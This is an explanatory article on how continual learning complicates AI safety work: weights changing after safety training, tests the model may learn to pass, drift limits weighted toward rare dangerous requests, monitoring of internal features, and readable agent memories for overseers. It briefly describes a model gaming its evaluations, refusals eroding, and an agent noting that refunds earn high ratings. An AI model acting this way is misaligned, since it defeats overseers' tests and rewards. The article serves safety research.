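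In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan says that many methods for giving a model good values, and for testing it, assume a single model that stays the same. Developers now make the final changes to the weights, because safety training comes near the end and nothing changes the weights afterwards. With continual learning, learning from customers' tasks would come after safety training. A model could also learn dangerous information that its developers had removed from its original training data.

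Testers could give a model artificial memories before release to simulate those it might form later. Subramani, Arike and their co-authors think this would be expensive and not very realistic, because real memories form over months, with each event leading to others. Repeating the tests during use would help, and the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues offers one way to do this for stored memories. But if the model also learns from the tests, it may just get better at passing them.

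The Oxford group suggests keeping logs of what a model learns, separating the parts that hold safety behavior from the parts that learn, and requiring new tests once a model has moved too far from the version that passed. The last rule needs a way to measure how far the model has moved, and an average over all requests could miss the most important changes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model goes from refusing such requests 99% of the time to refusing them 1% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 4.5 on those requests but only 0.00045 when averaged over all requests. Any limit on drift would have to give extra weight to rare, dangerous cases.

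Inspecting the network directly might catch such a change sooner. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. Evans's work on persona vectors is a step toward this, finding internal patterns for traits such as flattery or malice that researchers can monitor. But the Oxford group notes that most current methods describe a network that isn't changing.

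### What a changing model would make easier

Continual learning could also make some values easier to maintain. If a model misjudged an unfamiliar situation, its developers could quickly retrain it on the mistake. Subramani, Arike and their co-authors think this fix might last longer than adding a line to the model's instructions, but they are not sure that a method that works well for skills would work as well for values.

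Readable memories would also let overseers see what an agent has concluded from its work, as well as its reasoning on the current task. Overseers might then find the note that equates refunds with high ratings before it costs much money. One reader suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is harder to fake than what it says, and so may be better evidence of its values. An honest agent with a detailed memory could also explain its past decisions more accurately. Current models often can't, because the software has already deleted the reasoning behind those decisions.
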